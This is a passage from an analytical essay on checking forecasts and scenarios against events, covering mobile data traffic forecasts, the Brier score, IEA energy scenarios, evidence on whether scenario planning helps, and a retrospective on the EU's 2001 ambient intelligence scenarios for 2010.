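These changes explain the 2005 errors, but the UMTS Forum knew about all of them by 2011, when its analysts had data on smartphones, app stores and video. They more than doubled the 2020 forecast for the model country but still expected world traffic to grow only 33-fold in ten years, or about 42% a year. Actual growth was far above that for most of the decade, and in 2018 it was still 95%, according to Light Reading's *Ericsson lops exabytes off stats and shows why telcos don't spend*.

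The Forum's forecast for "dongles", plug-in modems that connect laptops to a mobile network, was cautious. It had the average dongle in the model country using about 15 GB a month in 2020. In November 2010, a Scandinavian operator had said that its first 4G customers, all of them using data cards, already used 14 to 15 GB. These early customers were probably unusually heavy users, so the Forum had some reason to discount them. But their usage showed how much data people use when the connection is fast enough, and by the end of 2025 the average smartphone in the world used 22 GB.

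Commercial interest doesn't explain why these forecasts were low. The Forum's members included equipment makers, who gain when governments and operators expect heavy traffic.

### Too high: extending the smartphone boom

China gave ITU the 2015 estimate in the table. Its analysts fitted a curve to the yearly growth rates of world traffic from 2005 to 2012 and extended it to 2030. The method uses only past growth and does not model scenarios or people.

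The resulting forecast was for traffic to grow about 54% a year throughout the 2020s. But in the last year of the analysts' data, from 2011 to 2012, traffic had grown by only 48%. The earlier years, when traffic more than doubled every year, pulled the curve up. Many people were getting their first smartphone in those years, and that source of growth would shrink as fewer people were left without one.

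Subscriptions and use per subscription both contributed to the error:

| World, 2025 | Forecast in 2015 | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions, without machines | 13.8 billion | About 8.8 billion | 1.6 |
| Data per subscription per month | 39.4 GB | About 16.6 GB | 2.4 |
| Total traffic per month | 543 EB | 146 EB | 3.7 |

The forecast for machines was even further off. The analysts expected 34 billion machines on mobile networks in 2025, but Ericsson counts about 4.5 billion. They had assumed that machine connections would grow fastest around 2020 and not reach saturation before 2030.

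Another estimate in the same ITU publication is labelled a "scenario" instead of a "forecast" because different assumptions would give a different result, which is also true of every forecast in the table.

William Webb, the former Ofcom research head who expected no new wireless technology for 20 years, attributes slower growth to people's limited free time. Once they fill it with video, there is little more to download. He expects mobile data use to level off by 2027, and Light Reading reports that he made similar forecasts in 2016.

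Webb was right that growth would slow. ComCom's *Mobile data traffic* (2025), a page from the Swiss communications regulator, shows yearly growth falling from nearly 100% in 2018 to 20–25% in 2024. But growth has since stopped falling. Traffic including fixed wireless reached 229 EB a month in the third quarter of 2026, up 22% in a year, according to Telecompaper's *Global mobile data traffic up 22% in Q3* (2026). Part of this traffic is home broadband, which Webb's argument doesn't cover. Even so, Ericsson expects the average smartphone to use 25 GB a month by the end of 2026, about 14% more than a year earlier. That growth is slow by past standards, but it would be surprising if use levelled off within a year.

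### How good is Ericsson's record?

Ericsson's forecast from November 2019 is the best in the table. At the time, traffic was growing by just under 70% a year. If that had continued for six years, traffic would have grown about 24-fold, but it grew about sixfold. Ericsson's analysts had allowed for most of the slowdown.

Ericsson predicted the number of smartphone subscriptions to within 1%. The company expected each smartphone to use 24 GB a month, and the outcome was 22 GB. Ericsson says augmented reality and other data-hungry services did not spread as it had expected. It also underestimated fixed wireless traffic, which partly offset the first error. Total traffic including fixed wireless was 203 EB, compared with a forecast of 213 EB.

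But Ericsson judges its forecasts against its own estimates of traffic, and those estimates change. In November 2023 it put traffic in the third quarter of that year at more than 140 EB a month. Six months later it cut the figure to about 130, after regulators and operators in some populous countries had reported lower numbers. The revision, which went back to 2022, was about 7%, roughly as large as the error in the 2019 forecast. A difference of a few percent is therefore weak evidence of a forecaster's skill.

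Ericsson also sells the equipment that carries the traffic, and Light Reading argues that equipment makers need traffic growth to persuade operators to buy. The usual safeguard against possible bias is to compare the forecasts with figures from operators and regulators, and the 2024 revision shows that this can lead to a correction.

The latest forecast is for 582 EB a month in 2032, including fixed wireless, which implies growth of about 15% a year. The main uncertainty is whether new devices and AI services will spread. Ericsson has modelled two cases for 2025 to 2031. Traffic sent from phones to the network triples if AI accounts for 8% of the growth in traffic, and grows fivefold if AI accounts for 20%. AI apps send more data than most services because people upload pictures, speech and documents. The 2019 forecast went wrong on this kind of assumption about devices that had not yet sold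 widely. Ericsson now prefers several scenarios to a single forecast in such cases.

### What traffic says about society

Traffic data show some social changes. Traffic rose after 2007 because billions of people got smartphones and used them for entertainment. The data also show inequality between regions. At the end of 2025, the average smartphone in sub-Saharan Africa used 5 GB a month, less than a quarter of the world average.

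Comparisons between countries can mislead, though. The average smartphone uses 37 GB of mobile data a month in India, Nepal and Bhutan, and 25 GB in Western Europe. Many people in India have no fixed broadband, so they use mobile data for video that a German would watch over home Wi-Fi, and the higher figure doesn't mean that Indians use the internet more. In 2011, ITU cited an estimate that Wi-Fi and fixed networks carried 80–90% of indoor smartphone traffic.

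Traffic figures also mostly reflect video, which made up about 75% of mobile data at the end of 2025. A text message uses almost no data, yet Forge noted in 2005 that texting was the only service many people used. Generative AI apps are a current example. On one network that Ericsson measured, their share of mobile data rose from 0.06% to 0.31% in 18 months, according to infoWire.pl's *Raport Ericsson Mobility* (2026). Someone who asks a chatbot about an illness may be making an important decision, but the conversation uses less data than a few minutes of video.

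Most importantly for societal scenarios, total traffic doesn't show who uses the network. ITU reported that in 2010 the top 10% of mobile data subscribers generated about 60% of the traffic. In the invented town, 100,000 people with different habits used 126,000 GB a day. The total and the spectrum the town needed would be the same if 36,000 heavy users were online and the other 64,000 people were offline.

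## How scenarios can be checked against what happened

A traffic forecast gives a number and a year, so anyone with the later figures can check it. Scenarios are harder to check, and many scenario writers think nobody should try. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments and publishes new scenarios every year, describes its scenarios in *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) with the phrase "none of which is a forecast". On this view, events can't prove a scenario wrong, because its writers never said it would happen.

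### The "not a forecast" defence

The scenarios in a set contradict one another, so most of them won't match events, and a critic who counts those mismatches as mistakes is faulting planners for following the method. Scenarios are also conditional. The IEA's two exploratory scenarios, for example, don't assume that governments will meet aspirational goals such as those of the Paris climate agreement. If governments then do more than a scenario assumed, the scenario hasn't failed, and it may even have prompted them to act.

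Kahn said in 1979 that there was no presumption that a scenario should be taken seriously or reflect the real world, though some did (quoted in Pielke 2025, *Hits and Misses*).

Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* offers a more careful defence, based on the economist G. L. S. Shackle's work. Shackle rated possible outcomes by how much each would surprise a person if it happened. Unlike probabilities, which must add up to 100% across a complete list of outcomes, these ratings need not add up to any fixed total, so four contradictory futures can all be wholly unsurprising. This is roughly what planners mean when they call all four plausible.

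These arguments defend a single scenario better than a set. Planners who publish four scenarios have chosen them from a huge number of possible ones, so a client will reasonably conclude that these four deserve attention. If events turn out unlike any of them, the client has prepared for the wrong things. Even on Shackle's terms, an event can count against a set if it would have astonished the planners who wrote the scenarios.

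Anything that all the scenarios in a set share, such as the 2029 launch of 6G in Ikezumi's four stories, is effectively a forecast.

Finally, people act on scenarios regardless of the caveats attached to them. RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis* reports that many readers of the IEA's latest set are asking which scenario is the most likely. Atkinson, Sieminski and Mills (2026), who criticize the agency in *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts*, treat its scenarios as the basis of forecasts and warn that bad ones send money and political effort to the wrong places. *Using scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (2019), by the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, reports that more than 90% of the staff who answered a survey of Dutch government departments and related research institutes used scenarios. PBL publishes many of these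 scenarios and acknowledges that people don't always use them as intended.

Pielke takes a middle position that seems right. He accepts that scenarios aren't predictions, but argues that they must be somewhat plausible to be useful in practice, and that comparing them with events shows how well their makers could imagine plausible futures.

### Five ways to check a set

A scenario set contains several kinds of claims, and each kind needs its own test. The table applies five tests to Shell's 1972 and 1973 scenarios.

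| Test | What it can show | Result for Shell |
|---|---|---|
| Mark single statements | Whether the details were right | Right about a supply disruption, but two years out on the date |
| Ask whether the outcome fell inside the set | Whether the range was wide enough | No for price: the highest figure was $6.15 a barrel, far below the price after the embargo |
| Ask whether the chosen uncertainties proved decisive | Whether the planners studied the right things | Largely yes: the producers' reasons to hold back oil mattered a great deal |
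| List what no scenario contained | Blind spots | The Arab-Israeli war |
| Score probabilities | How well the planners judged likelihood | Only one to score: they called the disruption certain, and it came |

Shell's planners do well or badly depending on the test, which is one reason why people still argue about them.

Individual statements in scenarios are easy to count, but one total for the whole set is unfair because the scenarios are meant to differ. If one scenario has 6G everywhere and another has it only in cities, at least one of those statements must be wrong. It is fairer to score the statements that all the scenarios share, and then score each scenario separately.

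Checking whether the outcome fell within the set of scenarios is a weak test of a scenario matrix, because the matrix is usually built to cover every outcome on its axes. The Wireless 2030 grid, for example, is divided by whether innovation in Britain is fast or slow and whether people are keen or reluctant, so whatever happens by 2030 will fit somewhere on it. The test is informative only for features that the axes don't fix, such as how much data connected vehicles use. Even then, the width of the range matters, because the actual figure could easily fall between the lowest and highest figures in the British scenarios without the set having been useful to anyone.

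Judging whether an uncertainty was decisive is harder, because it requires an explanation of why events turned out as they did and agreement on what the axes meant. The European Environment Agency's review of scenario research describes a study by van 't Klooster and van Asselt, who sat in on more than 20 meetings of a project at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research. The team used the axes in three conflicting ways. At first they stood for the two most important driving forces. When stakeholders objected that two were not enough, the team called the axes scaffolding to take down later, and some members then wanted to keep them as the foundation. Someone checking the project 20 years later could get a different answer depending on which meaning they used.

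Every scenario leaves out almost everything, so the only events worth counting as omissions are those that no scenario included and that would have changed what the client did if one had.

### The Brier score

If planners attach probabilities to their statements, events can be turned into a score. The usual one is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

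Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

Here p is the probability stated for an event, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and n is the number of events. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Suppose a planner in 2020 made three statements about a city in 2025 (all invented):

| Statement about 2025 | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
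| Most homes have 5G coverage | 0.9 | Happened (1) | 0.01 |
| Most residents book doctors' appointments online | 0.7 | Didn't happen (0) | 0.49 |
| A new mobile operator enters the market | 0.2 | Didn't happen (0) | 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.54, so the score is 0.18. Answering 50% every time would give 0.25, so the planner did better than that, though three statements are far too few to show skill. If the planner had said 90% for online appointments, that one confident mistake would have raised the score to 0.29, worse than answering 50% throughout, despite the two good answers.

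Because the score squares the error, planners also do best on average by stating the probability they believe. If an event has probability q and the planner states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. For an event with a 70% chance, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and exaggerating to 100% raises it to 0.30.

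Most scenario planners don't state probabilities, and a checker can't fix this by assuming the scenarios were equally likely. If four scenarios each get 25%, the score is 0.19 whichever one comes true (lower is better), so a careless set scores the same as a brilliant one. If none comes true, the score improves to 0.06, because 25% is fairly close to 0 in all four cases. The checker has to add a fifth option, "none of these". If the planners gave that option 0%, the score is 0.15 when one scenario comes true and 0.25 when none does. A planner who wants a fair score should therefore say how likely it is that none of the scenarios will come true.

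Some of the best evidence that scenarios improve forecasts comes from Brier scores. *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis* (Wicke, Dhami and colleagues, 2019) cites two studies, Mellers and colleagues (2014) and Chang and colleagues (2016), in which people trained to think in scenarios made better forecasts of world politics. The training included warnings against over-predicting change and against giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%, faults that Tetlock had found in experts who worked through scenarios. Some of the gain may have come from these warnings rather than the scenarios.

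### Forecasts inside students' scenarios

In early December 2015, Wicke and colleagues asked 40 final-year students at a Turkish university to imagine that Turkey had banned all Syrian refugees from entering. After a short lesson in brainstorming, the students wrote as many scenarios as they could for the next six months, 135 in all. They had not been asked for forecasts, but 35 of the 40 included some in their first scenario, and the researchers counted 176.

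Wicke and colleagues report that Turkey took such a decision a few weeks later, which let them compare the forecasts with events from January to June 2016. They counted a forecast as accurate if they found evidence for it in sources such as the BBC or the World Bank, and as inaccurate if they found none. On average, 45% of a student's forecasts were accurate. Accuracy varied widely between students, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points, but was not related to how many forecasts a student made.

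Vague wording makes the figure hard to interpret. The researchers classed 78% of the forecasts as general, such as "There are other countries which help Syria", which would be hard to prove false in any six-month period. In about a quarter of the forecasts, the student didn't say which direction the change would take, as in "It might affect unemployment rate". The researchers found no significant link between precision and accuracy, which is surprising if vague forecasts are easier to get right. Their rule may explain this, because a vague forecast is also hard to confirm from the news.

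A larger problem is that the study has no baseline for its 45% success rate. A reader who disbelieved every forecast would have been right slightly more often than one who believed them all. But so many things could have happened in those six months that a list of random events would have scored far below 45%. To find out whether the scenarios helped, the researchers needed a second group of students who made forecasts without writing scenarios, or a simple rule such as "the last six months will repeat themselves". They conclude that brainstorming scenarios appears to be a reasonable way to make forecasts, but without a comparison the study can't show whether it is better or worse than other methods.

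A coherent scenario can evidently contain many forecasts that don't come true. The researchers rated 98.5% of these scenarios highly for coherence, and more than half highly for completeness and plausibility, all of which are usual standards for judging scenarios.

### Old predictions and the trouble with hindsight

Longer records exist for predictions about technology. Two reviews give a rough idea of how often these come true:

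| Review | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* | Americans' predictions of new technology and its effects | Less than half had come true or were on the way |
| Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* | 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener called "very likely" in 1967 for the rest of the century | Fewer than half came true in time, but about 80% in computers and communication |

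Wise found that people predicted the effects of technology significantly less accurately than the technology itself, and that general expertise helped little, if at all. Albright found that forecasts were more than 50% accurate only in computers and communication. The steady improvement of computer chips may explain why, since anyone who extended that trend would have got many of the innovations in that field right. A scenario about networks may therefore describe the devices accurately but be wrong about the people using them.

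For *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and his colleagues at MIT collected forecasts of the telephone's effects on society, made between its invention in 1876 and the Second World War, and compared them with what happened. One popular forecast, that the telephone would defeat crime, came from journalists and reformers, not from police experts or the people who built the telephone system. The source of a forecast therefore mattered, but Pool's team was more troubled by how few significant forecasts by historians and social scientists there were to check.

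Hindsight distorts checks of scenarios against events because an outcome seems obvious once it is known. William Orton, president of the Western Union Telegraph Company, is often mocked for turning down Bell's telephone patents when they were offered to him for $100,000 in 1876. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* describes what Orton could see at the time. His company had more than 7,000 telegraph offices and carried nearly 20 million messages a year, over 300% more than a decade earlier. He was wrong, but the evidence he had did not make the telephone an obvious rival.

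Whether a forecast came true can depend on when it is checked and how generously. Many people in the 19th century expected the telephone to bring concerts and news into the home. A Hungarian company sold such a service from 1893 and had more than 6,000 subscribers at its height, before radio made the idea obsolete. Someone checking the forecast in 1950 would have marked it wrong, but a generous checker could mark it right today, because video makes up most of the data that mobile phones receive. A post on ibiblio about Pool's book says that the telephone is still a work in progress and that any final assessment of it therefore comes too early.

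Both problems become worse when the checker has several scenarios to choose from. If each scenario independently has a 10% chance of resembling events by luck, the chance that at least one of four fits is 34%. With 16 scenarios, the number the Oulu group produced for 6G, the chance is 81%. A planner can then cite a scenario that fits and leave out the others.

The remedies take little effort. Before looking up what happened, the checker can set the comparison date, using the scenario's own horizon, and list the statements to check. One person can write the list and another can judge the statements. Reporting results for every scenario, including those that matched poorly, removes the temptation to single out the most accurate one.

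### Thirty years of energy scenarios

These problems are easiest to see together in the IEA's scenarios, because the agency publishes them every year with numbers. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland compared every edition from 1993 to 2022 with what happened. They describe the results in pv magazine, a solar industry publication, and Pielke has reviewed their data separately. The main comparison is between outlook scenarios, which follow current policies, and normative ones, which work towards climate goals.

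| Quantity | Scenarios | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy demand | Outlook | Close to the scenarios |
| Total energy demand | Normative: growth levels off from about 2020 | Demand kept rising |
| Electricity from coal | Outlook, 2006–2008: a massive increase | The IEA had cut its projection substantially by 2010 |
| New solar capacity each year | Normative | Far more than in the scenarios |
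| Electricity from nuclear power | Normative: rapid growth | Less than in every normative scenario since 2010 |

Total demand rose almost in a straight line, interrupted only by the financial crisis and the pandemic, so extending the past trend might have matched it as well as the IEA's model did. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much the model added.

The shortfall in nuclear power is weak evidence of poor foresight, because governments can decide not to build what a normative scenario calls for.

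The IEA's scenarios for solar power clearly fail every test that applies. The world did more than even the most ambitious ones required, so the outcome fell outside the whole set, and a lack of government ambition can't explain the gap. In the 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions, yearly installations peak at 657 gigawatts in 2040, but the world installed 593 gigawatts in 2024 alone. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer blame the model, which they think includes too little battery storage and too little use of electricity to make fuels. Their own group's research puts solar capacity in 2050 at 63 terawatts, four times the IEA's figure. They therefore have a rival estimate to defend, but the installation figures don't depend on that estimate.

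Pielke thinks the IEA's analysts could not imagine such rapid progress, and that in cases like this, scenarios built on "what if?" may be more valuable than scenarios limited to what seems plausible today. An agency that took this advice would publish stranger scenarios, and more of them would be wrong, but the set would be more likely to include what happened.

The long record can also make it seem as if there is more evidence than there is. Each year's edition builds on the last, so 20 editions that underestimate solar power are closer to one repeated mistake than to 20 separate ones. Yearly publication does let the agency correct itself, as it did with coal.

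### Futures that nobody wrote down

If a set of scenarios is meant to prepare people for surprises, reviewers should check whether it contains any. Several have done so without waiting for the year the scenarios describe.

A US commission on national security, led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, examined 20 earlier scenario studies in the addendum to *New World Coming* (1999). Five followed Shell's method closely and six used variants of it. According to the European Environment Agency, the commission found that all 20 tended to extend current concerns into the future and rarely considered startling developments. The commission's own main report, however, warned of large terrorist attacks on the United States two years before those of September 2001.

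In 2005, Van Notten and colleagues examined 22 scenario studies for discontinuities, meaning sharp breaks with existing trends. Only 11 of them contained any, and ten of those 11 relied on discussion and judgement instead of a formal procedure. No study based on a computer model contained one. One would expect this if modellers mostly estimate relationships from the past and assume they will continue.

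Scenarios may also be too much alike. Balarezo and Nielsen (2017), in *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, report that a researcher named Bacon compared 13 scenario studies of Russia's future and found the same few stories in all of them: a best case, a worst case, more of the same, and differences between regions. They also list reasons why planners avoid scenarios that break with the present, including organisations' dislike of uncertainty and threatening futures.

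These reviews weaken the claim that a typical set of scenarios covers the important possibilities. They can't show that the sets were inaccurate, because a study that includes no sharp break will look good if no break comes. Tetlock's experts gave too much probability to change, so adding upheavals to every set would have drawbacks too.

Crawford and Wright (2022), in *The value of mass-produced COVID-19 scenarios*, rated 213 scenarios written in the first six months of 2020. They asked whether decision-makers from the affected communities had taken part, how the writers had gathered information and whether anyone had updated the scenarios later. Most of the reported processes were of lower quality, and most of the content was too general for a particular community to act on. Ratings like these are useful because a client can make them before paying for the scenarios to be used. Crawford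 and Wright didn't test whether better-made scenarios match events better.

### Can a scenario be wrong and still useful?

Many planners would accept much of this criticism but say that scenarios were never meant to be accurate predictions. Hulme and Dessai, whose 2008 article the European Environment Agency summarises, argue that a scenario can succeed by matching the future, by leading to decisions that hold up well, or by teaching something to the people who make it. They use British climate scenarios from 1991 to 2002 to show that a set of scenarios can be judged in each of these ways.

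Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future (IFTF), an American research organisation, argues that a scenario should be "usefully wrong". When he checked a forecast he had written in 2010, he found that its gloomiest parts, including the declining legitimacy of governments, had held up best. He had also wrongly assumed that governments would be acting seriously on climate change by 2020. He recognised this error as part of a habit of expecting institutions to behave responsibly, and now knows to correct for it.

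#### Do companies that use scenarios perform better?

There is very little evidence on whether scenarios lead to better decisions. The European Environment Agency's review of 52 works found no study that had gone back to organisations after a scenario exercise and tested whether their strategies had proved more robust, meaning that they worked reasonably well in many different futures. The closest was the comparison of British companies by Phelps and colleagues in 2001, in two industries:

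| | Water supply | IT consulting |
|---|---|---|
| Companies studied | 22 of 28 (17 used scenarios) | 100 of about 2,000 (50 used scenarios) |
| Financial results of users | Higher return on capital, weakly significant | Higher profit and return on capital |
| Other results | Worse customer service | Higher reported efficiency and satisfaction with planning |

Only 104 of the IT firms used scenarios, and they may have differed from the other firms in many ways. For the water companies, Phelps and colleagues suggest that return on capital and customer service conflict, and that scenarios helped companies concentrate on return on capital. If so, the method worked for the owners but not for the public, which matters to anyone hoping that scenarios will improve the social effects of a network.

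Later research has added little. Balarezo and Nielsen started with 409 articles, kept 137 and found only two studies of company performance. They consider the first, by Phelps and colleagues, tenuous because its samples were small and it left many other factors uncontrolled. The second relied on interviews in which managers at nine companies judged their own work. Balarezo and Nielsen conclude that the evidence does not support a link between scenario planning and performance. This reflects a lack of good studies more than evidence that scenarios fail, though companies had been using the method for about 40 years by then.

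#### Do people learn from them?

The evidence on learning is slightly better, though most of it is self-reported. In one study that Balarezo and Nielsen describe, nine people at an American educational institution felt their organisation learned better after a scenario project. In another, 129 people in eight organisations reported a stronger culture of learning, but the researchers did not assess whether anyone had learned anything.

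In a more informative test at a water agency in southern California, RAND researchers showed managers, technical staff and elected officials three ways of presenting the uncertainties of climate change. Participants found traditional scenarios the most objective and the easiest to understand and explain, but less helpful for planning than the alternatives. One alternative was scenario discovery, in which analysts run a computer model many times with different assumptions and look for the conditions in which a plan fails. Participants rated it highest for planning, although they found it the hardest to understand.

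Managers can also fail to learn from scenarios that bring bad news. In a rare published account of their own failure, Hodgkinson and Wright describe a company whose options all looked bleak. When the scenarios made this clear, the senior managers found ways to avoid discussing them.

#### A dissenter after fifty years

The futurist Graham Molitor wrote in 2009, after about 50 years in the field, that he could recall no scenario exercise that had been "worth the time and effort spent", though he allowed for exceptions. He had never seen scenarios make a major contribution in a large company, business group or government office. *Questioning Scenarios* (2009), the introduction to a journal debate about his article, also reports his complaint that scenarios reinforce the present. The Hart-Rudman commission found something similar in its 20 studies.

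Burke (2009), in *From Strategic Foresight to Conversations about Alternative and Desired Futures*, largely agreed with Molitor. Wilkinson (2009), in *Scenarios Practices*, called Molitor's article timely but pointed out that the use of scenarios had increased significantly since 2001. This growth shows that clients keep asking for scenarios, but it doesn't show that the scenarios help them. Molitor's testimony and Shell's success story both rely on what insiders remember, and neither includes a record of what the same managers would have decided without the scenarios.

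## Everyday life with ambient intelligence: the scenarios for 2010 and 2020

These checks can be applied to scenarios about society, such as four short stories about an ordinary day in 2010. The European Commission's advisory group on information technology, ISTAG, commissioned the stories in May 2000. The Commission's research institute in Seville developed them in two workshops with 35 experts, some from Philips, France Telecom and DaimlerChrysler.

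*Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues, 2001) describes ambient intelligence as computing built into furniture, clothes, vehicles and roads, so that people's surroundings recognise them and respond to their needs, often without anyone noticing. The term came from workshops in 1998 at Philips, the Dutch electronics company, and a Philips executive chaired ISTAG, the group that oversaw the scenarios. The European Commission wanted the scenarios as a starting point for deciding what research to fund in its next programme.

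### Four ordinary days

In one scenario, Maria, a business traveller, lands in a Far Eastern country with a single communicator on her wrist. It handles the immigration checks while she walks, and her rented car opens as she approaches. Her software agent has obtained priority access to the congested city centre as part of a deal with the hotel and the car-rental company. This privilege for rich visitors was so contentious that the government had to spend the toll money on public transport.

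Dimitrios works for a food company and wears a "Digital Me", software that learns his habits and answers calls in his voice. During his coffee break it stalls his wife, and it gives a stranger with the same heart trouble a list of nearby pharmacies without revealing who Dimitrios is. It also finds a girl in Egypt whom his son can interview for homework, with live translation. A longer version adds that his wife hates the device and that he lost some of his data when the provider's server crashed.

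Carmen asks her home to find her a lift to work and rides with a driver going the same way. She orders food on her fridge and collects it from a locker at the corner shop after the shop has closed. When pollution rises, the city automatically slows every car.

Annette and Solomon study the environment in a local learning centre, in a group aged 10 to 75. The room discusses their homework with them and plans their day. When Solomon joins, the room asks his permission before fetching his record from another centre.

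Ducatel and colleagues placed the stories on two axes, one running from efficiency to sociability and the other from the individual to the community. Maria's story is about individual efficiency, Dimitrios's about one person's social life, Carmen's about an efficient city, and Annette and Solomon's about a sociable community. The axes describe what people use the technology for, so all four uses could exist in one country at once, unlike the alternative futures in a scenario matrix. In every story the technology works and people adopt it, so none shows what would happen if Europeans turned it down.

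The group presented its stories as plausible futures, not predictions, but it also made some forecasts. It expected Maria's and Dimitrios's stories to come true first, then Carmen's, which needed heavy investment in infrastructure, and Annette and Solomon's last. It thought companies would have to agree on common platforms by about 2003 or 2004. The experts did not expect speech recognition to work in everyday settings by 2010, although Dimitrios's device depends on it.

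### Devices and the arrangements around them

The table separates each device from the social arrangement that the story assumes around it. The 2026 column mostly follows *How close are we to a vision for 2010?* (Eden, 2026), in which a technology blogger went through the stories line by line 25 years after they appeared. The 2010 column relies on products then on sale and on two academic retrospectives, *Ambient Intelligence* (José, Rodrigues and Otero, 2010) and *The AMI innovation narrative* (Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon).

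| Device or service | Social arrangement | 2010 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria: one communicator replaces laptop, phone and organiser | One vendor packages all of a traveller's services | Smartphones did most of this, through separate apps | Device: works, as a phone. Arrangement: partial, since a few big companies control much of it |
| Maria: identity checks while walking | Governments trust one another's digital identities | Passport gates at some airports | Device: partial, since travellers still hold a passport to a reader. Arrangement: absent |
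| Maria: keyless car with route guidance | The city runs the guidance | On sale from private companies | Device: works. Arrangement: absent |
| Maria: an agent bargains with hotels and car-rental firms | People let software make deals for them | Absent | Device: absent. Arrangement: absent |
| Maria: a hotel room adopts the guest's settings | Guests give the hotel their preferences | Absent | Device: absent. Arrangement: absent |
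| Dimitrios: software answers calls in his voice | Family and colleagues accept talking to a copy | Absent | Device: partial, since voice cloning works but few people trust software to reply. Arrangement: absent |
| Dimitrios: his software advises a stranger's software on medicine | People pool private data, and software decides what to reveal | Absent | Device: absent. Arrangement: absent |
| Dimitrios: video phones in public places | People stop carrying phones | The opposite happened | Device: absent. Arrangement: absent |
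| Dimitrios: video calls with live translation | Parents let software find foreign children for theirs to call | Video calls without translation | Device: works. Arrangement: absent |
| Carmen: software finds a lift and pays for it | Commuters share cars with people going the same way | Car-sharing websites; Uber's first rides | Device: works, with card payment. Arrangement: partial, since most drivers are professionals |
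| Carmen: ordering on the fridge, collecting from a locker | The corner shop becomes a delivery point | Online groceries, few lockers | Device: partial, since lockers are common but people order on phones. Arrangement: works |
| Carmen: tolls, and automatic slowing of cars | Drivers accept remote control | London charged drivers by number plate | Device: partial, since cities have tolls and variable speed limits. Arrangement: absent |
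| Annette and Solomon: a room coaches students and plans their day | People of all ages learn together in local centres | Absent, though experts could join by video | Device: partial, since language models can do some of the coaching. Arrangement: absent |

As of 2026, four of the 13 devices work much as described and five work in part. Only one of the 13 social arrangements exists as described, and two exist in part. Someone else could divide the stories differently and get other totals, and Eden is one observer, but the gap between devices and social arrangements is wide. It is consistent with Wise's finding that Americans before 1940 predicted technology better than they predicted its effects.

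Eden wrote in early 2026 that software agents like Maria's were "not even close". AI agents have improved quickly since, so this is the row most likely to change. The social half of the row also depends on whether people let an agent spend their money.

Most of what the scenarios got right arrived through the smartphone. Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon point out that the phone does more or less what Maria needs without anticipating anything. The experts had expected computing to move into walls and objects, and in Dimitrios's story few people still carry a phone.

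Dimitrios's story was expected to come true sooner than Carmen's, but the phone also changed that order, and hers has matched events better. Private companies could offer lifts and deliveries through an app, without the rebuilding of city infrastructure that the experts thought her day required.

The best social forecasts are in the commentary on the stories. In a note on Dimitrios, the experts suggested that companies might give devices away to young people and earn money from profiles and personalised advertising, which would pay only if people shared personal information freely. Facebook opened three years later. A note on Maria says that as services move to digital identities, people who refuse them may have fewer choices because of the cost of running two systems. The British analysts put almost the same problem into their Slow Progress scenario for 2030.

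These notes may have aged better because they cover who would pay and who would lose out, while the stories mostly show a satisfied customer on a day when nearly everything works.

### Why the look-backs disagree

Some reviewers judged the vision by its devices and networks. Florez-Revuelta and Chaaraoui, one at Kingston University and the other at Google, recognise Amazon, Google, Skype, Facebook, Dropbox and Fitbit in the stories in *Technologies and Applications for Active and Assisted Living. What's next?* (about 2016). This reading is generous, since Maria, for example, keeps her presentation on her employer's own server rather than on a service like Dropbox. The two researchers also acknowledge that adoption was much slower than expected. In many Western homes, only gas and smoke detectors and heating or ventilation controls had become common, and most of those were far from "smart".

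The same chapter lists predictions from an ambient intelligence roadmap that a European research network published a couple of years after the stories. The roadmap correctly predicted that people would be widely using satellite positioning and networks beyond 3G by 2015. It also predicted that computers would surpass human logic and learning, that machines would write most software, and that PCs would run for more than a year on a small battery. Florez-Revuelta and Chaaraoui cite the list to show how hard prediction is. A decade later, the software prediction looks much less strange, while PC batteries still last hours, so how accurate such a list seems depends a good deal on when it is reviewed.

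Other reviewers assessed how intelligent the systems were. José and colleagues found in 2010 that systems able to anticipate people's wishes were far from achieved, and that more and more researchers doubted whether anyone wanted them. Research teams kept building new systems from scratch instead of adding to one another's results. Markopoulos (2016), in a retrospective in the field's own journal, agrees with both groups of reviewers, concluding that people already largely live with ambient intelligence but that "true intelligence" remains elusive.

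The harshest judgement of the vision came from Emile Aarts, the Philips scientist who had done most to promote it, and his co-author Grotenhuis. They wrote in *Ambient Intelligence 2.0* (2009) that the original ideas no longer held and that people did not want technology that pushed them to be as productive as possible. They proposed "synergetic prosperity" instead, meaning digital products that balance people's needs with those of the community and the planet.

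They said people's desires had shifted, partly because of the financial crisis. But Philips had earlier evidence that people had never had the original desires. In 2002 it opened HomeLab, a house full of hidden cameras where researchers watched people use prototypes. By 2003 a Philips researcher had reported from interviews that people wanted the home of the future to be like the home of today, and feared technology that would interfere in their lives.

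Eden instead explains the shortfall by the lack of open standards. He thinks most of the stories would be possible today if governments and companies had adopted them, and he also regrets the lack of long-term investment. The 2001 experts had named common platforms as a condition for the scenarios, so on this view the scenarios failed because nobody met it.

José and colleagues put more blame on the stories. Technologists usually write such scenarios to show off a problem that their technology can solve, so they make everyday life much simpler than it is. For example, Philips tested a shop window that tracked a shopper's eyes and displayed the shoes she was looking at. But people often shop in pairs, and the window couldn't tell whose eyes to follow. Some testers also disliked seeing their gaze shown on a large public display.

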